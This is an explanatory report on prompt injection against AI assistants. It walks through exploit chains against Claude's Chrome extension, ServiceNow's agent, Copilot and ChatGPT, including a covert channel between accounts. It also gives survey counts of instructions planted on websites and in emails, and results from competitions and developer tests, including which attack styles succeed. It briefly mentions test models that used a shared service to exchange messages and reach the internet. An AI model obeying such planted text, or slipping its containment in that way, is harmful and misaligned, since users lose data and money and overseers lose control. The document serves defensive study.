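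Chrome lets web pages send messages to an extension, and the extension's developers choose which pages it accepts them from. Claude's extension accepted one type of message that contained a prompt, and passed the prompt straight to Claude. Anthropic had built this feature for a demonstration shown to new users. The extension checked the sender's address, but it accepted every subdomain of claude.ai (any address ending in ".claude.ai") as well as the main site.

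One of those subdomains hosted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Their code came from the company Arkose Labs, not Anthropic. Yomtov noticed a version number in the puzzle's web address and tried lower numbers until he found an old copy that was still online and had a weakness the current version lacked. The old copy accepted messages from any website without checking the sender, and it displayed their text as web code instead of plain words. Together, these mistakes allowed cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's code runs as though it were part of someone else's site.

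A hostile page could therefore load the old puzzle in an invisible frame and send it a message containing code. The code ran on Anthropic's subdomain and sent a prompt to the extension. Because the subdomain's address had the expected ending, the extension put the prompt in Claude's sidebar as a request from the user.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that neither flaw mattered alone. An attacker could do little with the bug in the puzzle unless other software trusted the puzzle's address, and trusting every subdomain is harmless as long as all of them are secure. Anthropic's developers could have inspected all of their own code and still missed the bug in Arkose's.

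Claude could still have refused a request that looked harmful in itself, as it refused suspicious code in Zenity's tests, but it could not have refused on the grounds that the request came from a stranger. Anthropic's other safeguards would probably have had the same difficulty. The probes scan fetched content, and this prompt did not arrive that way. The classifier would have found that Claude's actions matched the apparent request. Koi does not discuss these safeguards, and Anthropic may have added some of them later.

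In Koi's video, a malicious website steals a token that works in place of a password and gives lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the user's chat history or sent emails in the user's name. Yomtov's claim that the attacker "completely controls your browser" goes further than what the video shows. For example, a bank that asks for a new code before each payment would still have asked for one. Koi sells software that checks companies' browser extensions, so it gains from strong wording, but Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day. Koi reports no victims.

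Anthropic released a corrected extension on 15 January 2026, which accepts these messages only from the exact address of the main site. The company closed Koi's report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people who had not updated the extension could still be attacked through the old puzzle. Arkose Labs learned of its bug on 3 February and blocked the faulty copy on 19 February, eight weeks after Koi's first report. Either fix was enough to stop the attack, but only Arkose's protected people who had not updated the extension.

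The corrected check still relies on the main site, claude.ai, being secure, because the extension would accept messages from an attacker who could run code there. The flaw described by Malwarebytes shows that false requests could also come from a rogue browser extension.

### An administrator's email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed that an outsider with no login who knew an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator in the software, then have an AI agent create new accounts with full privileges.

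The attack combined two weaknesses. First, ServiceNow's Virtual Agent API, which other programs use to communicate with its chatbot, relied on a secret that was written into the software and was the same across the platform. Anyone who learned it could pass as a trusted program. Second, the software linked the conversation to a ServiceNow account given only an email address, so the attacker never went through the login page. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* explains that the attack bypassed both two-factor authentication and single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many services.

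Like Meta's missing email check, the ServiceNow flaw was a failure to verify who was making a request. Each successful request at Meta gave access to one person's account, whereas an administrator's account at ServiceNow could give access to a whole organisation's records. According to AppOmni, those records might include customers' Social Security numbers, health information and financial records.

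The impersonation did not depend on a language model, but the AI agent made it more useful to an attacker. A simple chatbot that answers questions and files requests limits what an impostor can do, whereas an agent with permission to create accounts can create one for him, with a password he knows. Fixing the original bug would not remove that account, so a victim would also have to search for accounts that no real administrator had created.

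The flaw's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), was published on 12 January 2026, although ServiceNow had reserved the number on 28 October 2025. GCVE, another vulnerability database, credits the discovery to AppOmni's Aaron Costello and classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That classification suggests that fixing the identity check would solve only part of the problem, because the software also ran with more privileges than its task needed.

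GCVE's entry includes an assessment that lists exploitation as "none". This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack would have left a record of an administrator creating an account, which an organisation might easily have taken for routine work. ServiceNow released corrected versions of both affected products and urged customers to install them.

### Links that typed a prompt into Copilot

A web address can contain extra text, called a parameter, that the site reads when the page opens. Search engines use parameters so that people can share a link to a set of results. Microsoft's Copilot assistant treated the text in one parameter as a prompt, so a stranger could put a request in a link and send it to someone.

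The security company Varonis gave the name Reprompt to its attack on the consumer version of Copilot. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, the victim clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link and did not have to type anything or install a plugin. The common advice to check where a link leads would not have helped, because this one led to Microsoft. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* notes that the method needed neither an email with a hidden prompt nor a compromised website. Underhill (2026) reported on 14 January in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* that Microsoft had patched the flaw.

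Five months later, the same company published a similar attack on the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how a link supplied the prompt and two conventional web bugs helped get the data out. The attacker could steal emails, meeting details, private files and two-factor codes. The codes matter most for account security, as Brave's test of Comet had shown.

The United Nations University describes another Copilot flaw, which gave an attacker's prompt the same permissions as anything the user typed and let it keep running after the user closed the tab. The prompt could reach linked Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts. Researchers used the flaw to extract whole emails, some containing passwords that people had forwarded to themselves or colleagues.

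Links that contain a prompt are convenient, and Microsoft could keep them but have Copilot fill in the text and wait for the user to send it. Some people would send the prompt without reading it, but others might notice an odd request.

### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, part of a security company, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker send commands to a victim's ChatGPT session and collect the results from his own account. The attacker still had to plant an instruction before he could send these further commands, so the model had something to detect.

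ChatGPT runs code in containers, small computing environments that are supposed to be isolated from one another. Containers have no direct connection to the internet, but code often needs ready-made software packages, so OpenAI let containers fetch these from an internal service that ran a program called Artifactory. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the login details in each container let it read and edit the labels on stored packages.

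Two accounts could therefore exchange messages through the labels. Check Point, which compared the service to a shared clipboard, wrote a value from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that larger amounts of data could be split across several labels and reassembled.

To use the channel against someone, the attacker first had to get the victim's session to check the labels for commands. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for others) with the instruction in its settings. Without such a step, the attacker could not pick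 an account and read its mail.

After that, when the victim asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's command, carried it out and left the result in the labels. In the demonstration, it retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker could choose what to steal later, because the planted text only pointed ChatGPT to the place where it would find commands. ClawSwarm's heartbeat file worked on the same principle.

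The victim had little chance of noticing. A small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer, but according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), only after ChatGPT had read the mail. A company monitoring for traffic to suspicious servers would have found none, because the data travelled through OpenAI's own systems. eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app performs an action. If that setting covers reading as well as sending, a user who had asked about something else might have wondered why ChatGPT was requesting access to Gmail.

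OpenAI has shut down the Artifactory service that Check Point used. Mynavi News presents this as a response to Check Point's warning, whereas eSecurity Planet says only that the channel no longer existed by the time Check Point finished its report. OpenAI had another reason to shut it down. In August it disclosed that experimental models in its internal security tests had used Artifactory to exchange messages, and later to reach the internet. No outsider directed those models, and ilSoftware.it notes that the incident involved different vulnerabilities. But the incident had already shown that isolated environments could exchange messages through a service they shared.

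Check Point had found another way out of the same code environment earlier in the year. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single malicious prompt could use this path to the public internet to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* reports that OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself, fixed it fully on 20 February and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

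A third route got past Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting meant to contain the effects of prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the leak to the feature that previews web pages written in a chat. 송's *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (2026) reports that the preview mishandled pop-up windows and that OpenAI patched the flaw on 18 September. Lockdown Mode is designed for cases where the model has already been fooled, so a bug in it removes the protection when users need it.

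Concern about ChatGPT's access to other services goes back to plugins, add-ons that provided this access much as connectors do now. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published two posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, about using prompt injection to reach private data through plugins. He called one technique "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after cross-site request forgery. That December, he wrote that OpenAI had begun to address a data leak in ChatGPT.

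### Repairs to code and repairs to a model

Flaws in ordinary software are easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow planted text, and the repair is easier to verify. On 18 January, Koi ran its attack against the corrected Claude extension and received an error message. Rewording the prompt would not have helped, because the extension now rejects the sender before any text reaches Claude. A failed injection, by contrast, shows only that one wording failed against one version of the model. Perplexity's repair of Comet seemed to work until Brave tested it again.

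The Cloud Security Alliance calls the protections inside a model "soft boundaries", guardrails that the model follows but can cross. An address check or a shared package service is different because engineers can correct it or switch it off.

A complete patch can still leave people exposed. When Yomtov found the flaw in Arkose Labs' puzzle, the company already had a sound version but had left the old one online. Anthropic's fix did not protect users with an older version of the extension, and ServiceNow's fix protected only the organisations that had the update.

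New bugs also keep appearing, because companies keep adding ways to send an assistant a request. Claude's extension accepted a message created for a product demonstration, and Copilot accepted a parameter meant to make links more convenient. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January, but that did not prevent SearchLeak. Developers can reduce such bugs by giving each new feature as little authority as possible, for example by letting a demonstration start only one fixed task instead of running any prompt it receives.

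The ChatGPT case falls between the two kinds of repair. OpenAI could close the channel completely, but Mynavi News points out that this did not end the underlying method of misusing an assistant's permissions. The same planted instruction might work again if an attacker found another way to get the data out. Closing such channels helps prevent theft, because the attacker has to receive the stolen data. It does less to prevent account actions, such as deleting files or changing a delivery address, because these don't require sending anything back to the attacker.

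## Measurements of hidden instructions on websites and in email

Researchers have searched large collections of web pages for text addressed to AI systems, because demonstrations of what planted text can make an assistant do don't measure how many people are planting it. They found thousands of examples. Most were meant to disrupt, repel or identify automated readers, and a few were requests for money.

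Before these searches, in 2024, Vladislav Tushkanov described real cases of hidden instructions on Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky. According to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, most real cases before its 2026 report were minor, such as CVs with instructions for a screening model to hire the applicant, or messages meant to keep out scrapers (programs that copy web content).

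### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The most thorough count is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. They looked for 3,963 phrases, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions to a machine.

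Those instructions were on 9,676 pages and only 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The study's headline figures are higher, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because the researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched both for the instruction phrases, so the added cases can't be used to estimate how common planted text is. About half of the 2,042 hosts carried the same order to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely. Almost the same number had an instruction in a field called X-LLM. The two groups are probably the same hosts, which would suggest that the instructions came from one operator or one piece of software.

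The count is too low in some respects. It covers only text that matched known phrases, so it misses unusual wordings, most other languages and instructions inside images. A site could also show its payload only to AI visitors, in which case Common Crawl would never receive it.

In another respect, the count overstates the danger. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and browsers don't display. An assistant that reads only the page's text would not receive them.

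Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Visitors' comments, which Brave and Zenity used in their demonstrations, accounted for less than 2%. That share might be higher on Reddit or X, since Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

### What the planted text asked for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by purpose. Some had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

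| Purpose | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Improving the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Extracting data | 13 | 0.1% |

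No category covers payments or account actions. The reviewers derived the categories from the texts, so a large group of instructions to make payments would probably have received its own category. A few might be among the 2,632 instructions with no clear purpose. The search may have missed others, because a page can tell an assistant to buy something without telling it to ignore anything.

The closest examples to account misuse are among the 13 attempts to extract data. Some told the assistant to email its confidential instructions or secret keys to an outsider, which would involve using an account. Even if all 13 had asked for an email, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of the instructions. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database.

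Some site owners in the study try to protect account registration by adding an instruction to their sign-up forms for any AI system to include a particular word, so they can detect when an assistant fills in the form. Moltbook's instructions, by contrast, were meant to get assistants to register.

Of the Common Crawl pages for which the Internet Archive had a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained the planted text at that time. This fits site owners with a lasting objection to scrapers better than it fits fraudsters, whose pages tend to be short-lived.

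### Pages that ask for money

Unit 42 found more requests for money in data from its own monitoring systems. Four of the 12 cases it published in March 2026 sought a payment. One page tried to sign the user up for a paid subscription, another asked for a donation, and a third tried to make the assistant buy running shoes. The fourth contained a hidden comment telling the assistant to send $5,000 through PayPal.

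The written description of Unit 42's chart puts "unauthorized transactions" at 6.2% of detections. This figure is probably right, although the description probably has an error elsewhere. It gives 5.5% for attempts to get past content moderation, while the main text gives 9.5%, and the chart's shares add up to 99.5% with the higher figure but only 95.5% with the lower one. Unit 42 does not publish the number of detections, so 6.2% could mean half a dozen pages or several hundred. The category also includes pages that only redirect people to a fraudulent payment link.

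This share can't be compared directly with the Common Crawl results. A security company's systems may encounter more scam pages than a general archive does, and Unit 42 was not limited to one published list of phrases.

Unit 42 can seldom see whether a payload worked, so its severity ratings reflect the harm the payload would cause if it did. A personal website with a hidden line about deleting databases counts as "critical", even if its owner meant it as a joke. Unit 42's most elaborate example is an advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad-checking system.

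Text addressed to an AI system is not always an attack. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it describes.

*AI threats in the wild*, published by Google in April 2026, reports a search of several editions of Common Crawl for hidden instructions to AI. Google's Gemini model sorted the candidates before people reviewed them. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, or efforts to deter AI readers. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the reader's files, but most of these came from site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The report lists no category for payments.

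The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest in such attacks but gives no absolute numbers, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's results and research by the security company Forcepoint. It describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, though they appear on only one page in 124,000.

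Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler look more like organised crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that one posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both cases the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that an assistant would be more likely to find them, which a prankster would have little reason to do.

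### Website chatbots that accept a forged conversation

Attackers can also use chatbots that websites have already installed. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined 17 plugins that small businesses use to add a chatbot to their sites. It found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. The researchers checked 200 of these sites, and the chatbot answered on 125.

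Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites in 2024, let visitors forge the conversation history. A language model doesn't store earlier messages, so the software has to send it the whole conversation each time. These plugins kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back, so a visitor could change what the chatbot had supposedly said earlier. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which normally come from the developer and which models are trained to prioritize above all others.

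Forging the conversation history made attackers three to eight times as likely to get unintended behaviour from the chatbot, such as writing program code. Using the chatbot to write code costs the website's owner money but doesn't affect a customer's account. The risk is greater if the chatbot has tools, for example to look up orders. Three of the eight plugins, including the two most widely used, supported tools. Kaya and colleagues found that strict instructions from the developer could keep a chatbot from taking on unrelated tasks, but gave limited protection against misuse of its tools.

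The most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites in 2024, has since fixed the flaw. Its maker runs the server that handles the conversations, so the fix probably reached all of those sites at once. The second most popular plugin now records a warning when it detects a forgery but remains vulnerable.

The study also looked at chatbots that read text from strangers. Fifteen of the plugins could copy a website's pages into the chatbot's source material, and they did not separate the shop's own text from customers' reviews. Seven of these plugins passed this material to the model as system messages, so a hostile review could have the same authority as the developer's instructions.

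To see how often this happened in practice, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Customer reviews appeared on 36 of the sites. The researchers asked the chatbots on those sites about particular complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

The study's summary reports this as about 13% of e-commerce websites, which is too broad. The figure applies only to shops with one particular chatbot, and with a sample of 100, their true share could easily be between 8% and 21%. The figure may also be too low, because some chatbots that refused to discuss customers might still have read the reviews. It measures exposure. The researchers planted nothing on the sites and did not report finding a hostile review there.

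### Emails written for two readers

Email is a more direct route for an attacker than the web, because he can choose who receives the payload. In July 2025, the security company Barracuda reported that its analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). It published more examples on 7 October 2026, and Arntz summarised them for Malwarebytes five days later in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (2026).

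One email contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for an assistant. Such instructions could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, drawing attention back to an email the recipient had ignored. Another email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, to its summary.

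The second example could lead to a large loss even if the assistant had no access to accounts. An employee who trusted the summary would make the change, and the money would go to the attacker. A phone call to the supplier would prevent this, but limiting the assistant's permissions would not. If the assistant could edit payment records itself, the same text might cause it to make the change without the employee.

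Arntz does not give a number of emails or report any victims. He notes that hidden text reaches the model only if the assistant's software passes it on. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* also warns that indirect injection can get past an assistant's guardrails and compromise the data in an inbox. Barracuda, Malwarebytes and KnowBe4 all sell protection against hostile email or software.

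OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises another Barracuda finding, about emails padded with hidden harmless text to confuse spam filters. The hidden text contains no instructions for an assistant, so these emails should not be added to counts of prompt injections, although this much larger figure sometimes appears in the same discussion.

### Who could count the victims

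The surveys count payloads and don't measure how often assistants obeyed them. As in the boot-review example, an attack can fail at several points between the page and the account. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 100 of their payloads could disrupt a model's summary of a page, but not whether an assistant would then take an action.

None of the three web surveys identifies anyone who lost money or an account. The confirmed losses of 2026, on Instagram and from Grok's wallet, began with messages sent directly to the assistant.

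The companies that run assistants are best placed to fill this gap, at least where they keep records of what an assistant read and which tool calls followed. Khodayari and colleagues sent the payloads they collected to the providers of the models they tested, including OpenAI. A provider could search its records for those payloads and publish the number of sessions in which an assistant read one and the number in which it then did something the user had not requested. Google and Microsoft could do the same for email, since each runs a mail service and an assistant that reads email.

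The owner of a website chatbot may not see the evidence. When Kaya and colleagues tested them, none of the eight plugins that accepted forged histories showed the forgeries in its dashboard, and most plugins did not show which web text the chatbot had retrieved. With some plugins, the full exchange was visible only in the logs of the company that supplied the language model, so an owner whose chatbot had misbehaved would have to know to look there.

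Some website owners already have records of how many machines obeyed instructions planted on their sites. The collection includes 598 honeypot instructions on 18 hosts, designed to make AI visitors reveal themselves, for example by requesting a particular page. One tells the visitor to add two numbers and send the answer and the name of its model. Each correct answer in that site's log is good evidence that a model followed a stranger's instruction. Many of these visitors are probably scrapers with no account to misuse, but the logs would still show how often planted instructions work outside a laboratory.

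Unit 42 lists two Stripe payment links and a PayPal address that appeared on pages with payloads. Stripe and PayPal know whether any money arrived. If none did, those pages caused no losses through these accounts, but a payment would not prove that an assistant had sent it.

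## Controlled tests of how often assistants obey planted instructions

Controlled tests can measure how often assistants obey planted instructions, because the testers know what the user asked for, what text the assistant read and what the attacker wanted. Attack success rates in recent tests range from zero to 92%. Differences between models explain some of that range, but much of it comes from how the testers counted.

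### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 language models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, which had a $40,000 prize pool. Anthropic proposed it, and Anthropic's models were the most resistant. Favouritism by the participants probably doesn't explain this, because Gray Swan hid the models' names from them.

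In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the assistant used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing email. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The participant tried to make the assistant take a specified harmful action by writing text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as a product review. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the participant had to use a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

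In 32 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the assistant had made the harmful tool call, and a language model then scored the assistant's final reply, mainly on whether it kept the user from noticing the harmful action. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

The published rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round, leaving 37. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Over the whole contest, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

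More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2 (4.8% of the time). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

### What the competition's rates measure

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they needed, while a real attacker who leaves a comment on a web page usually knows neither. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

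For account actions, however, the published rates may be too low, because they count only attacks that the assistant also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate. Opus 4.5 concealed the action less often, in only 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment matters if the user can still undo the damage, but a user who is told about a payment a minute later may already have lost the money.

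The rates also count every exploratory attempt as a failure. Participants could see the assistant's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attacks, about 13% of which succeeded.

### Attacks that worked on more than one model

The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others. Those that had worked on a resistant model were effective on many other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5, although they succeeded at least a quarter of the time on the weaker models.

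A low success rate against the strongest model can therefore be misleading for people who use other models, because the few attacks that succeed against it are also the most likely to work on an assistant built on a cheaper model.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 types. The most successful type, imitating the model's reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. Other fairly successful types included telling the model to stop looking for danger, offering it rewards or threatening it, and imitating the formatting that separates a user's message from other text. Emotional appeals worked least often, at 1.6%. These differences are small compared with those between models, and the average attempt combined four types, so it is hard to attribute success to any one type.

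Attacks that encoded or disguised their text succeeded 3.4% of the time, close to the overall average. This supports the view that the Morse code in the Grok theft received more attention than it deserved, although nobody in the contest is known to have used Morse code.

One family of attacks presented the conversation as a simulation that the planted text controlled. With only small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer could train a model to recognise that family, but the next family of attacks might look different.

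### Providers that plant instructions in their own listings

The competition's harmful actions were all things the user clearly did not want. A company selling a product has the subtler aim of getting the user to agree to something she might otherwise have rejected. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), using assistants that make suggestions without being asked.

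In each case, an invented user had to choose among three products or services, such as grocery memberships. One provider could add text to its own listing, which the assistant would read. The provider knew nothing about the user and could not change the facts about any product. In the added text, it claimed that the platform had chosen its product for the assistant to propose. It also told the assistant to relate the product to whatever the assistant knew about the user's needs, and to offer help with the next step.

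GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six language models took turns playing the user. The researchers ran 144 cases with the planted text and 144 without it for each simulated user in each of three existing test environments. With the planted text, the average share of cases in which the user chose the provider's product rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in the PARE environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in TGL, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in ProPerSim. When GPT-5 played the user and five other models took turns as the assistant, the average increases were smaller, between 27 and 33 percentage points.

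Some of the promoted products were worse and more expensive than their rivals. With GPT-5 as the assistant, no simulated user chose them without the planted text, but between 12.5% and 89.6% did when it was present, depending on the environment and the user. Even these products met the user's basic requirements, so the study does not show that a provider could sell people something useless.

The instruction to draw on the user's private information had the largest effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 in both roles, telling the assistant to promote the product raised the share of users who chose it from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling it to use what it knew about the user raised the share to 79.9%, so the provider benefited from private information it never saw. The same addition made little difference in ProPerSim, where the assistant already receives that information.

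This study involved no real purchases or human participants. The models playing the users did not approve every proposal, and in a follow-up they rejected all those with an unsuitable configuration. But their choices varied widely. In TGL, without any planted text, Gemini 3 Pro chose the provider's product in 35.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.4%. Real people might be more suspicious than these models or pay less attention.

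The effect was also weaker in longer conversations. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 tasks, each with up to five exchanges, in which a provider wanted something the user had good reason to refuse, such as permission to publish a private thank-you note as a testimonial. Full approvals rose from two to six with GPT-5 in both roles, but fell from one to none with Gemini 3 Pro playing the user.

The study's main lesson is that asking the user to confirm a purchase protects her only if she can judge the purchase for herself. In this study, the assistant that asked for approval had also argued for the purchase. In Zenity's attack on Claude's Chrome extension, the user likewise approved a plan that the hidden text had shaped. The study did not test any defences, so it does not show whether a prompt written by ordinary software that listed the price and alternatives would have helped.

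### What developers publish

AI developers report their own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers' published results for their spring 2026 models. Anthropic reported results for tools, coding, computer use and browsing, including some for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported one score, for known attacks delivered through connectors. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. For Meta's Llama models, the comparison lists only AgentDojo, a set of 97 test tasks that Meta did not create.

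OpenAI has since dropped its connector test because recent models had nearly perfect scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead includes a test by Gray Swan, which reused 1,810 attacks from its competitions. With safeguards enabled, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reported that attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

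The table lists these figures alongside more detailed results for two older Claude models. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card, and Anthropic published the browser figures for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
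| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Within 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Within 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Within 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment, counted singly | Off | 8.0% |
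| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment, counted singly | On | 1.4% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios. That is a strong result if the attacker had 100 attempts at each scenario, as in the Opus 4.5 test. But the result depends on the attacks used, and stronger attacks have sometimes succeeded against Opus 5 when it had no added safeguards.

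Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September introduces Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a newer, more capable model. The Opus 5 results may not apply to them.

OpenAI also has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, whose indirect injections succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for the earlier model. But OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker's methods in particular. The Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra would handle text written by an outsider.

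### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The fourfold gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the table may not reflect a fourfold difference in resistance, because the two rates come from different developers. Both developers used a Gray Swan benchmark and allowed 15 attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card, according to Schneier, and 27.0% in OpenAI's report. The developers may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. Because the same model's rate can differ by about a third between reports, small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is more resistant than another.

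Comparing each model with Sol within the same report partly avoids this problem. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. Opus 5 was therefore probably more resistant to these attacks than Astra, though by how much is uncertain.

Other figures in the table measure different things. The browser rates for Opus 4.5 are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, even though the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The rates for Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The 1.4% and 57.1% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

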